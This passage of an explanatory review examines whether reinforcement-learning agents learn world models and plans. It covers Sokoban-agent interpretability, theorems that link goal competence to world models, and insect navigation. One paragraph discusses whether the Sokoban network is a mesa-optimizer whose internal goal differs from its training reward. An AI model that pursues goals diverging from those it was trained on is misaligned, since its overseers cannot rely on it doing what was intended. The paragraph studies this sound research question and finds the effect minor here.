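Bush and colleagues chose these examples, built many of the levels by hand, and describe the evidence as qualitative. In a quantitative test that supports the same conclusion, they held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra rounds. Over those rounds, the decoded arrows became better predictions of what the agent went on to do.

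The agent also seems to give itself extra time to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it sometimes walked in a loop without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. They called this pacing. Most of the 13,702 loops they collected on medium levels began within the first five steps. They explain that training had favoured stalling while the plan was still poor.

The plans were poor when a loop began. The probe's F1 was 51%, compared with 68% at matching moments in other episodes. F1 rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during loops and by 0.60 outside them. That difference is weak evidence on its own, because a worse plan has more room to improve.

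Experiments provide stronger evidence that the loops give the agent more time to compute. Forcing the agent to stand still for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early loops. The researchers also stopped the agent just as it was about to walk a loop and held it still for as many steps as the loop would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path it would have taken after the loop for at least 30 steps. They also retrained the network with an extra action, doing nothing, that was penalized less than moving. The smaller the penalty for doing nothing, the more the agent stood still instead of walking in loops, while the total time it spent on both barely changed. Most of the loops therefore probably serve to give the agent time to compute, though a few may be accidents.

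### Rewriting the plan

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To see whether the arrows matter, Bush and colleagues changed them. For each label k, the probe has a list of weights wₖ. The researchers added these to the network's memory g at a chosen square:

g′ = g + wₖ

The researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent would normally take, and a long one. They wrote "never" on squares along the short route and a single arrow at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels where the agent had to choose its own route and 200 where it had to choose a route for a box.

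| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe weights | Agent's route: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random changes of about the same size worked surprisingly often, and their success varied a lot from one set of random weights to another, so some of the effect may come from just disturbing the network. The researchers' changes still worked much more often than random ones, especially in the third layer. In the examples that the researchers decoded, they supplied only the first arrow of the long route and the network filled in the rest, as one would expect if it was planning around the change.

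Taufeeque and colleagues objected that most of these were toy levels that needed little long-term planning. They tried a more precise intervention about 24,000 times on hard levels. Changing a box's arrow changed the direction of the push 49.3% of the time. Many of the failures were attempts to cause a push that would have made the level unsolvable. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the figure rose to 82.5%.

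Changing the agent's own arrows worked only 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% by a more generous count. Bush and colleagues had already suspected that the network mainly plans the boxes' routes and then fits the agent's movements to them. When the researchers stopped intervening to hold the agent to a bad plan, it usually formed a better one and followed that.

The arrows appear early in training. Bush and colleagues examined copies of their network saved every million steps during the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. As the arrows became easier to decode, the agent also began to benefit from extra thinking time. This timing fits the results of the interventions, but it adds little evidence because many abilities improve early in training.

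### How the network builds a route

Probes show what information a network contains but not how it got there. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) went on to examine the weights themselves. They found that they hardly needed probes, because many of the network's 96 channels (32 in each of its three layers) can be read directly. In a channel for "box right", for example, a high number on a square means that a box there will go right.

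The researchers labeled 59 of the network's 96 channels "path channels". Of these, 20 track the movements of boxes, 10 track the agent, and 29 combine several directions. Short-term path channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and long-term ones cover moves about 10 to 50 steps away. Having both lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times. It stores the later push in a long-term channel and transfers it to a short-term one after the first push is done.

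How the network builds a route is easiest to follow in a small example. The fragment below is invented, and the account leaves out many details, such as the exact strength of each signal. A wall runs below row C, and the agent has room to walk above and to the left of the squares shown.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | box | floor | floor | wall |
| B | floor | wall | wall | wall |
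| C | floor | floor | floor | target |

Pushing the box right leads to A3, a corner from which the agent could never free it. The good route goes down twice and then right three times.

1. **Starting points.** Kernels that respond to the picture of the board raise the numbers next to important objects. The box at A1 gets a positive value in both the "right" and the "down" channel. C3 gets one in the "right" channel, because a box pushed right from there lands on the target.

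2. **Extension.** Other kernels spread these values one square at a time. Forward kernels carry "right" from A1 to A2 and A3, and "down" from A1 to B1. Backward kernels carry "right" from C3 to C2 and C1. Turning kernels link the channels, so that "right" at C1 supports "down" at B1, since a box pushed down from B1 arrives at C1. The piece that started at the box has now met the piece that started at the target.

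3. **Pruning.** The wall at A4 produces a negative value in the "right" channel. The backward kernels spread negative values just as they spread positive ones, so they carry this value to A3, A2 and finally A1, weakening the bad route from its far end.

4. **Competition.** At A1, the "right" and "down" channels suppress each other. "Right" is losing strength while "down" has support all the way from the target, so "down" wins.

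The remaining arrows are "down" at A1 and B1, and "right" at C1, C2 and C3. To push the box down, the agent must stand above it, so another kernel copies the arrow from A1 into an agent channel, one square higher. The agent channels build a walking route to that square in much the same way. Another set of channels picks out the arrow on the agent's current square and spreads it over the whole board, and the output layer turns it into a move.

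The kernels that continue a route in a straight line have larger weights than those that turn it, so the network tends to turn a route only when it can't continue straight. These steps all overlap. In one real level with two equally good routes, both were visible in the first round, and the network had settled on one by the next move.

### Testing the mechanism

Taufeeque and colleagues tested parts of this account by disrupting the mechanisms it describes. In a level with two equally good routes, they zeroed the weights that let the two directions suppress each other, and both routes stayed active. In another level, a route growing backward from a target normally ran into a wall, faded, and was replaced by a better one. When they made the wall's negative values positive, the plan went through the wall.

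They repeated the second test on cases from 512 levels. Removing the negative value stopped the neighbouring part of the route from fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but only 48.9% for short-term ones. The short-term figure is probably lower because negative values in those channels come from competition between routes as well as from dead ends.

They also measured how much the network depends on information the path channels carry over from earlier moves. At each step they erased a channel's previous value and let the network recompute it from the current board, so the channel still worked but had no access to its past values. Doing this to all 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The comparison might be unfair because the first group is larger, so they repeated the test with 37 randomly chosen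 path channels, and the solve rate fell by 41.3%.

Changing the agent's next action by editing the channels worked better than editing through probes:

| What the researchers edited | Action changed as intended |
|---|---|
| Channels that spread the next action over the board | 99.7% |
| Channels that pick out the next action | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
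| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Box probe, from the 2024 study | 82.5% |
| Agent probe, from the 2024 study | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are weak evidence of planning, because those channels sit just before the output and are close to being the action itself. The 86.3% score for box path channels is stronger evidence, because these channels encode moves well before the agent makes them.

Most of this analysis concerns a single trained network. The researchers trained four more from different random starting points and used an automatic method to search them for the same features. All four had short-term and long-term path channels and kernels that extend routes in both directions, and most showed clear competition between directions. In the original network, this competition had emerged after about 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total. The solution therefore recurs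 across training runs, although all five networks share the same design and game.

Understanding the mechanism also let the researchers repair one of its failures. They had trained the network on 10 by 10 boards, counting the outer walls. On larger boards, the numbers in the path channels faded after 10 to 15 squares, so a long route never joined up. Multiplying the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2 kept them from fading, and the network solved a 40 by 40 level it had previously failed. (The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix says the plan got stuck in a loop at that setting.) The researchers also had to replace the output layer, which works only for the original board size, with a small probe that picks the next action. On much larger levels, the numbers still fade despite the fix.

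For a different sort of check, Du and Chung (October 2026) gave a team of AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked them whether it forms internal plans, in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* The research agents had no web access and did not see the findings of Bush and colleagues. Du and Chung divided those findings into 11 parts, and the research agents recovered an average of 8.33 (75.8%) over three runs. They were best at finding representations of future moves and worse at interventions, and they missed that the Sokoban agent searches from both ends.

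This replication is partial because the AI agents examined a network supplied to them and did not test whether planning would emerge in a new training run. Chung is also an author of the original study. The language models behind the AI agents date from 2026, so that study could have been in their training data. However, the same models recovered less than 20% of the findings in other research set-ups, so recall probably does not explain most of the result.

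### Is it planning or a set of heuristics?

A sceptic could accept all of these findings and still argue that DRC doesn't plan, but has only learned good rules of thumb, such as extending lines from boxes and backing away from walls, that happen to produce workable routes. Taufeeque and colleagues leaned partly that way in 2024. They were confident that the network had a plan, but concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search, which they defined as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and picking the best. They had looked for a stored value for each plan and failed to find one. The thinking time that a level needed also did not match the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

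The later work on the weights weakens the objection. It found routes that exist side by side, compete, and lose strength when they lead into a wall. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the network with the four parts that a search algorithm needs, and each has at least a partial counterpart:

| Part of a search algorithm | Found in DRC | Not yet identified |
|---|---|---|
| A way to represent states | Future moves, stored square by square | A full picture of the board after several pushes |
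| A model of what each action does | Kernels that encode how a push shifts a box, and negative values at walls | How the network works out that one box will block another |
| A rule for what to explore next | Extension from both ends, straight ahead before turning | How and when it switches between boxes |
| A way to value plans | Stronger routes suppress weaker ones | A separate score for each plan's outcome |

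The last row is the weakest part of the case. A planner should prefer a short route because it takes fewer moves, and DRC usually does choose the shorter one. To find out why, the researchers started the network with two half-built routes already in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short instead, it chose the shorter one. The path channels don't seem to record length. The network normally chooses a short route because it extends routes one square at a time and the short one is completed first.

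This doesn't have to count against planning. Breadth-first search, a textbook method, also finds the shortest route by spreading out evenly and stopping when it first reaches the goal, without comparing the lengths of finished routes. It matters more whether the network checks that a sequence of pushes would work before it acts. It clearly does this for walls, and the mechanism is known. For boxes that get in each other's way, Bush and colleagues saw plans change as if the network were checking, but the mechanism is unknown.

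DRC therefore plans by the definition used here, though it evaluates its plans crudely. It forms sequences of pushes, drops some that would fail, and acts on what remains. It relies partly on rules of thumb, as most search algorithms do. But a rule that only matched boards to moves would not explain why the agent does better when it stands still, or why it forms routes on a board with no agent.

The method also fails in ways that a hand-written planner would not. In the 2024 study, the network solved only 64 of 484 levels that were larger than its training boards in both dimensions, even with a replaced output layer. It failed on simple zigzag corridors once the board reached 16 by 16, however much time it had to compute. Moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason. The researchers could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels.

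Taufeeque and colleagues argue from their 2025 results that DRC is a "mesa-optimizer", a term Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a trained system that itself pursues goals through internal reasoning. Hubinger and colleagues knew of no examples at the time, but warned that such a system's goals might differ from those it was trained on. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that DRC's goal does differ slightly from its training reward, because the reward penalized every step while the path channels don't account for length. The difference does little harm here, since the shorter route usually connects first. Whether DRC is a mesa-optimizer depends on how much evaluation one requires of an optimizer.

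## The case that reaching many goals requires a model of the world

The evidence for maps and plans so far comes from a few trained networks, and a different network or game might have produced different results. Richens and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by proving that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have a world model. If they are right, Brooks's view that intelligent behaviour doesn't require one is wrong for such agents.

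### The theorem

The proof concerns an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) stay the same over time. The agent sees the complete state at every step and can get from any state to any other, though it may need many attempts.

A goal is a list of conditions that the agent must meet in order. Each condition specifies certain states or actions and whether they must occur now, at the next step, or eventually. The number of conditions is the goal's depth, n. A goal can also offer a choice between lists. In one example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine by a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To do well, it has to judge which is more likely to work.

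The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, meaning that it takes a goal as an input and can pursue many different ones. It doesn't have to be perfect. Richens and colleagues assume only that, for every goal of depth up to n,

(agent's chance of success) ≥ (1 − δ) × (best possible chance of success)

where δ is the agent's maximum failure rate. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

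They prove that anyone who can see how such an agent responds to different goals can calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition that happens half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most √(0.5/45), or about 0.105, if the agent can handle goals of depth 51. At depth 201 the error is at most √(0.5/180), or about 0.053, so making the goals about four times as deep halves the bound.

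The bound shrinks toward zero as the goals get deeper, for any δ below 1. Therefore, even an agent with a high failure rate must have learned the probabilities accurately if that failure rate holds for very long goals. Rare events are an exception. For a transition with probability 0.01, the bound at depth 201 is also about 0.01, so the agent could treat the event as impossible.

### How choices reveal probabilities

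The proof makes the agent bet on the outcome of its actions. Imagine a robot and a sticky door that opens on 70% of attempts. An outsider who doesn't know this figure gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. The robot must turn left or right, then try the door ten times. If it turns left, it meets the goal if the door opens at most k times, and if it turns right, it meets the goal if the door opens more than k times. The first turn therefore commits the robot to one of the two outcomes.

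| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | left |

The outsider repeats the question with increasing values of k. A perfect agent turns right until k reaches 7 and left from then on. The switch marks the median number of openings, 7 out of 10, which gives an estimate of 0.7. The outsider has learned how the door behaves without watching it or looking inside the network. More attempts give a finer estimate but require a deeper goal, because each attempt adds two conditions. Ten attempts need a depth of 21, and 100 attempts need a depth of 201.

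An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong value of k, but not by much. With δ = 0.5, the robot could switch at 6, 7 or 8. It could not turn left at k = 5, because that bet succeeds 15% of the time, less than half of 85%. If the door never opened, one of the two bets would be impossible to win, and even a poor agent would have to avoid it. This is why the error bound is zero for transitions that always or never happen.

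Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent doesn't need a world model if it pursues only immediate outcomes. Suppose an agent has to be in the kitchen at the very next step, and one action gets it there 90% of the time and another 60%. It should take the first, but it would make the same choice if the chances were 20% and 10%. They show that even perfect performance on goals like this puts no limit on what the probabilities might be.

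The theorem by Richens and colleagues differs from the "good regulator theorem" of 1970, which people often cite as proof that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that the "model" in the older theorem can be a policy that takes the same action in every state.

### Agents that do well only on average

A real agent might handle most goals of a given depth but fail a few completely. Its maximum failure rate is then 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing. To see whether the method would still work in such cases, Richens and colleagues trained agents on records of random behaviour in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents trained on longer records could handle deeper goals.

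Every agent failed some goals completely, but the models extracted from them still had a low average error. That error fell in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered deeper goals, which is the rate the theorem predicts for agents that meet its conditions. This is encouraging, although the world had only 20 states.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) has since proved a version of the theorem for agents that do well on average. Part of the error in this version depends on the average failure rate and doesn't shrink as the goals get deeper, so the guarantee never becomes exact for an agent that stays somewhat unreliable.

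### Randomised agents and hidden states

The original proof assumes that the agent always takes the same action in the same situation and that it sees the complete state. These assumptions exclude most of the agents in this debate. Recurrent policies often pick actions at random from learned probabilities, and researchers use them mainly where part of the state is hidden. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

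Randomness makes an agent harder to read. An agent that tosses a coin to settle every either-or goal has at least half the best possible chance of success, whatever the probabilities are, and its choices reveal nothing. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be below 1/2. Such an agent can still hedge when the two bets are about equally good, but it must favour the better one when the gap is large. For goals with m attempts, which have a depth of 2m + 1, the new bound is

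|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)L/m) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ))

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1 as before, the error is at most about 0.19 at depth 51 and 0.08 at depth 201. The guarantee is weaker than for an agent that doesn't randomise, but for deep goals the error bound still falls roughly in proportion to 1/√m.

Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. These goals compare runs of outcomes, such as the door opening once against it failing to open three times in a row. If a perfect agent bets on the single opening, the door must open at least 32% of the time. With many such comparisons, the error falls in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than in the original theorem.

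The bound for randomised agents also holds when the agent sees only part of the state, or nothing at all. Cifuentes calls this "somewhat counterintuitive", since an agent that can't tell where it is would seem unable to know its world. The bound still holds because the goals have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually come back to the door as often as it needs to. Only its first action takes judgement, and for that it has to know how often the door opens. It doesn't have to know where it is or notice when it has achieved a goal.

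The extension therefore gives little reason to think that an agent must keep track of its surroundings. Cifuentes adds that the result might not hold if the agent is penalized for taking too long, or if its goals are about what it observes instead of the true state. If every state looked the same, an agent could do perfectly on goals about observations without knowing any of the probabilities.

Nayebi's work on hidden states is more relevant to recurrent policies, because it deals with observations and memory. In it, the agent bets on whether a given series of actions will lead to a particular observation. Suppose two corridors look identical, but walking five steps forward leads to a kitchen 90% of the time in one and 10% in the other. If the agent's memory is in the same state in both corridors, it must bet the same way in both. Whichever way it bets, it will be right half the time, averaged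 over the two corridors. An agent that could tell them apart would be right 90% of the time.

The theorem generalises this example. Merging such histories increases an agent's loss more when the tests that separate them are more common and have more lopsided odds. If the loss is low enough, the agent's memory must distinguish the histories. A network like the blind navigation agents' would then need different memory states in the two corridors, although the theorem doesn't specify how they would differ.

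The conclusion depends heavily on how the agent is tested. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must distinguish situations that its goals never test. Even a perfect record on these bets shows only which outcome is more likely. To recover the actual probability, one has to offer the agent a series of choices between the outcome and lotteries with known odds, and see where it switches.

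### What an agent's values reveal

Few existing agents can take the complicated either-or goals that these proofs require. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026), which Richens also co-authored, studies a more common type of agent that learns to estimate values for simple goals. A Q-value, Q(s, a, g), is the total discounted reward that the agent expects for goal g if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

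Different environments can produce the same values, which researchers call value equivalence. In a maze with no randomness and a reward only for reaching the goal, the value of a cell is γᵈ, where d is the number of steps from that cell to the goal. With γ = 0.9, a cell three steps away is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73. Any two cells three steps away have the same value, so the Q-value of a move is the same whichever of them it leads to. An agent's values for this goal could therefore be perfect without determining the layout of the maze.

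A second goal can distinguish the two cells. If one cell is one step from the new goal and the other is five steps away, their values are 0.90 and 0.59. Each further goal rules out more of the possible layouts.

When actions have random outcomes, the values provide equations to solve. Q-values should satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g)]

The sum runs over all the states s′ that might come next, r is the reward for arriving there, and V is the value of going on from there. An action is worth the average of what its possible results are worth. Suppose an action leads to cell X with probability p and otherwise to cell Y. For some goal, arriving at X is worth 0.9, arriving at Y is worth 0.6, and the agent's Q-value for the action is 0.8. Then 0.9p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.8, so p must be 2/3. More possible destinations mean more unknown probabilities, and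 finding them takes more goals.

Q-learning, a standard model-free method, uses experience of the environment to adjust Q-values until they satisfy the Bellman equation. P-learning, a method from Letcher and colleagues, keeps the agent's Q-values fixed and adjusts a model of the environment instead. It starts with a guess at the model, computes the Q-values that the guess implies, changes the model to bring them closer to the agent's, and repeats. It needs the agent's Q-values, policy and rewards, but no further experience of the environment.

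If outcomes are random, having as many goals as there are states is provably enough to determine the dynamics for almost any choice of rewards. Without randomness, one goal is enough for almost any choice of rewards. The maze is an exception because its reward is the same in every cell but one, which leaves many cells with equal values. Other kinds of variety can't generally replace additional goals. With a single goal, the dynamics of some environments remain undetermined even given the Q-values of every possible policy at every discount factor.

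They tested this in FourRooms, a grid of 68 open cells divided into four rooms. They extracted a model from each agent and used it to compute policies for two goals that the agent had not trained on.

| Version | What moves do | Training goals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Go in the chosen direction | 1 | Model exactly right |
| Windy | Go in the chosen direction half the time, and to either side a quarter of the time each | 4 | Return on new goals within about 1% of the best possible |
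| Teleporting | Go in the chosen direction, but four cells send the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | Return on new goals within about 0.1% of the best possible |

Letcher and colleagues made two changes that made the first two results easier to obtain. In the deterministic version, they subtracted a random amount from the reward in each cell so that no two cells would have the same value. In the windy version, they restricted the model to moves between neighbouring cells. They made neither change in the teleporting version, and 20 goals were enough there, even though the theorem requires 68.

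### Four goals for a robot arm

Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, is a harder test because its states vary continuously. The theory for this kind of task requires infinitely many goals, but Letcher and colleagues trained agents to reach only four fingertip positions. The agents' Q-values were rough, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the model extracted from them had an error of 0.00012. Policies trained inside the model performed almost optimally on three new goals. One of these was to reach a certain joint speed, although the agents had trained only on positions.

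They then trained networks of 42 different sizes, ten times each. The better the agents of a given size performed, the more accurate their extracted models were, with a rank correlation of 0.98. This doesn't show that better models caused the better performance, because a larger network might improve both.

Some of the accuracy may come from the extraction method. When the goals don't fully determine the dynamics, P-learning's result depends partly on its initial guess. For Reacher, that guess was that the arm's next state is almost the same as its present one, which is a sensible starting point for any moving object. The blind agents' floor plans raised a similar problem, since the decoder could add walls that the agents hadn't encoded. But P-learning produced worse models from worse agents, so much of the information must have come from the Q-values.

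In another experiment, Letcher and colleagues trained two agents in MountainCar, where the agent drives an underpowered car out of a valley. One agent learned to reach certain positions and the other to reach certain speeds. The models extracted from the agents differed from the true dynamics about 42 times as much as they differed from each other. Letcher's group takes this as evidence that agents with different goals can learn nearly the same model. But if both models are wrong in the same way, the shared error could also come from the method that produced them.

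Letcher and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't cover hidden states or agents without Q-values, so they don't apply to the blind navigation agents or the Sokoban agents.

### Information in a policy, and a mechanism inside it

These results show that an agent's choices or values determine a model of its environment, but not that the network stores such a model separately or uses it to plan. A table of the shortest distances between every pair of towns is enough to reconstruct much of the road network, but a driver can look up a distance in it without using a map. An agent could similarly store the right action for every situation and goal in a table. An outsider could then work out the probabilities of what happens next by testing the agent on hundreds of goals, even though nothing in the agent computes them.

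Richens and colleagues accept this, writing that their theorem establishes the existence of a model in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". They add that the policy is a function of the network's internal activity, so the model must be encoded there as well. This is true of the network as a whole, but while the agent pursues one goal, its internal activity only has to determine the next action for that goal. The full set of probabilities might appear only in how the agent would respond to many other goals, so a probe applied during a single task could miss them.

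An agent that meets the theorem's conditions has a world model in the sense defined earlier, but that definition requires only the information, not a mechanism that makes predictions. The best reason to expect such a mechanism is that it would need less storage than a table covering every goal, which would be impossibly large. Letcher and colleagues cite work by Zhu and colleagues on environments whose dynamics take exponentially less circuitry to represent than their Q-values. A network of limited size might do better to store the dynamics and calculate the rest, though no theorem here shows that it must.

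Not all agents meet the theorems' conditions. The navigation agents accept only a location as their goal, so they can't be asked to bet on a door. "Eventually reach this point" is a goal of depth 1, for which the main theorem guarantees nothing, and the theorem on immediate outcomes doesn't cover it either. Without a deadline, the goal isn't demanding, because an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the point. Real navigation agents have to be quick, but the main theorem doesn't account for speed. The work on Q-values accounts for it through the discount γ, so it comes closer to describing agents that only reach points.

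The condition that the agent can get from any state to any other excludes some environments, including Sokoban, where the agent can't pull a box back out of a corner. Navigation in unfamiliar buildings also fits the argument's assumptions poorly. If each building counts as a separate environment, no agent can know the layout on arrival, so none can have a low failure rate on complicated goals from the start. If all the buildings together count as one environment, it doesn't meet the condition, because the agent can't walk from one building to another.

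A sceptic could also object that the theorem assumes most of what it proves, since having an agent bet on how often a door will open is close to asking it for the probability. Richens and colleagues describe their test goals as simple navigation tasks that one would expect a general agent to handle. The proof needs only a small set of these goals, and they think many other sets of simple tasks would also work. They also argue that it is better to assume competence, which we can measure, than to assume that an agent has a model.

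They conclude that designers can't avoid the difficulty of learning a world model by choosing model-free training, and that this removes a main reason for choosing it. Some researchers build the model in anyway. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) cite the theorems by Richens's group and Nayebi, noting that they hold "under formal assumptions", but give their agents an explicit world model.

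### When reward leads an agent to think

Even an agent that has a model may not use it to think before acting. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, ask when training by reward will lead an agent to think. Their agents can take ordinary actions or "thought actions". A thought action earns no reward and changes only the agent's internal thought state, not the environment. The thought state then affects what the agent does next.

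They first prove that the best possible policy never thinks. Thinking delays the reward, and a perfect policy would take the right action straight away. Thinking can therefore pay only while a policy is still imperfect. They then consider policy iteration, an idealised procedure that most model-free methods approximate. It replaces an ordinary action with a thought action only if

v(s, τ′) > v(s, τ)

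where s is the state of the environment, τ and τ′ are the thought states before and after the thought, and v is the reward the agent can expect under its present policy. In other words, the thought has to switch the agent to better behaviour that its policy already contains.

In one illustration, an agent in a corridor ten squares long has two thought states. In one it walks away from the goal, and in the other it walks toward the goal. After one round of improvement, it learns to switch thought states and then walk to the goal. After ten rounds, it walks to the goal without switching first.

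Hanna and Corrado tested the idea on a 5 by 5 grid. They first trained some networks to imitate an agent that wandered between the bottom right and top left corners, outputting the letter A when it set off for one and B when it set off for the other. The new task rewarded an agent only if it visited the bottom right corner and then the top left one. The trained networks learned this task much faster if they could still output the letters. One trained agent output A, went to the first corner, output B, and went to the second. Networks without the earlier training never learned the task, with or without the letters.

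So the earlier imitation, not the reward, supplied the behaviour that made thinking worthwhile. The thoughts activated skills the network already had and didn't predict anything, so thinking steps alone are not evidence of a world model or of planning.

Hanna and Corrado distinguish thought actions from the planning that Bush and colleagues found, which happens inside the network between actions. The Sokoban agent's loops resemble both, since they slightly reduce reward, as a thought action would, and give the network more time to plan. Looping can still be rational despite the proof that a perfect policy never takes thought actions, because a network with limited computation per move may be unable to find the best move at once.

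## The case that learning to reach goals is not enough

An agent is rewarded for reaching the goal whether or not it has a map, so if a simpler method usually works, the reward gives no reason to expect a map. Sceptics draw three conclusions from this that are easy to confuse. Some say that reward doesn't produce maps at all. Others say that it produces poor ones. Still others accept that it can produce good maps but object that an engineer could build one in with far less training. Finding a rough map in one agent would refute the first claim but not the other two.

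The oldest version of the argument is Brooks's claim that the world is its own best model. A stored model can be wrong or out of date, but a robot that senses often enough can check the world itself when it needs information. Brooks's robots had no central map. They ran several simple behaviours at once, such as backing away from obstacles, wandering, and heading for distant places, and each behaviour linked sensors to motors.

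This works only for things the robot can sense when it needs to know about them. The blind navigation agents can't sense a wall they bumped into a minute ago, so they are an awkward case for Brooks, as are insects. Desert ants can forage more than ten thousand body lengths from their nest, an inconspicuous hole in the ground, and still go straight back to it. They must remember something, but researchers dispute whether it amounts to a map.

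### New shortcuts from old memories

Bees can take shortcuts between places they have learned separately, and researchers have often treated this as a sign of a cognitive map. Cruse and Wehner (2011), in *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, simulated an insect that takes such shortcuts without one.

Their simulated ant keeps a running total of its movements since it left the nest, called the current vector. When it finds food, it stores a copy of this vector. To visit the food again, it walks in the direction given by

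(stored vector) − (current vector)

until the difference is zero. To go home, it does the same with a stored vector of zero.

Suppose food A is 30 metres west and 40 metres north of the nest, and food B is 30 metres east and 40 metres north. The ant has walked from the nest to each, but never from one to the other. It reaches A and finds the food gone. Its motivation to visit A drops below its motivation to visit B, so it switches to the stored vector for B. Subtracting its current vector from the stored one gives 60 metres east, so it walks straight to B along a route it has never travelled.

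The ant used only one stored vector to do this, although it looks like map reading. It can't compare the stored vectors for A and B, and it doesn't need to, because walking to A has already set its current vector. Cruse and Wehner propose an experiment to distinguish this ant from one with a map. The experimenter catches the ant as it leaves the nest, while its current vector is still zero, and carries it to A.

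| How the ant got to A | Current vector | Without a map, it walks | With a map, it walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| On foot | 30 m west, 40 m north | 60 m east, reaching B | 60 m east, reaching B |
| In the experimenter's hand | Zero | 30 m east and 40 m north, missing B by 50 m | 60 m east, reaching B |

The simulated insect also remembers landmarks. With each landmark it stores a direction to walk, which overrides the vectors when the insect comes near that landmark. If the insect reaches the end of its vector and sees nothing familiar, it searches in loops around the place where it expected to arrive.

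These rules are enough to reproduce the behavior in a well-known experiment by Menzel and colleagues, who trained honeybees to visit a feeder, caught them there, and released them somewhere else. If the feeder was east of the hive, the bees first flew west, as if they were still at the feeder. They then searched in widening loops, and most eventually turned and flew directly to the hive. Menzel and colleagues concluded that the bees had found their position on a map. The simulated bee does the same when its search happens to take it past a landmark whose stored direction leads home.

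Some of the real bees flew to the feeder first and then to the hive. To reproduce this, Cruse and Wehner had to assume that those bees alternate between the motivations to fly out and to fly home, and they could not explain why the motivation to fly out was active. Their main argument against a map is that the map hypothesis is more complex, and each extra assumption weakens that argument.

### Finding the way by matching views

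An insect may not even need vectors. Cheeseman and colleagues (2014) claimed to have proved that honeybees use a cognitive map. They had anaesthetised bees to shift their internal clocks, which should make them misjudge direction from the sun, but the bees still got home. Cheung, Collett and colleagues (2014), in *Still no convincing evidence for cognitive map use by honeybees*, replied that a proof needs at least "results that cannot be explained by other known mechanisms", and that Cheeseman's group had overlooked one such mechanism.

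In the mechanism they had in mind, a bee stores the view from the feeder as it faces the hive. When it is released elsewhere nearby, it turns until the scene in front of it matches the stored view as closely as possible, then flies forward. It doesn't need to know where it is or use the sun.

Cheung and colleagues checked whether this could have worked at the site of the experiment. They used photographs and online maps to reconstruct the skyline at the coarse resolution of a bee's eye. They then rotated the skyline from each of two release points in 2-degree steps and compared it with the skyline from the feeder. At both points, the best match was close to the direction of the hive. The landscape therefore probably contained enough information to guide the bees, although this doesn't show that they used it.

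Bees that visit several flowers in turn raise the same problem. *Radar Tracking and Motion-Sensitive Cameras on Flowers* reports that a simple rule can reproduce the efficient circuits that bumblebees develop, by joining learned flights between flowers into a route. The bees also kept visiting a place after the researchers removed its flower, as they would if they were following a routine.

Whether insects use maps is still disputed. According to the review *Unpacking the navigation toolbox*, most investigators agree that a map must at least place several locations in one coordinate system, so that an animal can work out a path between any two of them. The model in *Emergent spatial goals in an integrative model of the insect central complex* simulates a brain region involved in steering and works without such a map. The simulated insect can't retrieve a stored vector when it recognises a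 place, as it could with a map.

Real bumblebees seem to have that ability. In *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024) found that walking bumblebees keep several vectors in long-term memory and can recall them at a familiar location to find their way home. An ant that could do this might pass Cruse and Wehner's test by recognising A and recalling the vector that belongs to it. Patel and colleagues call these abilities fundamental requirements of a vector-based map, but they do not claim that bees have one.

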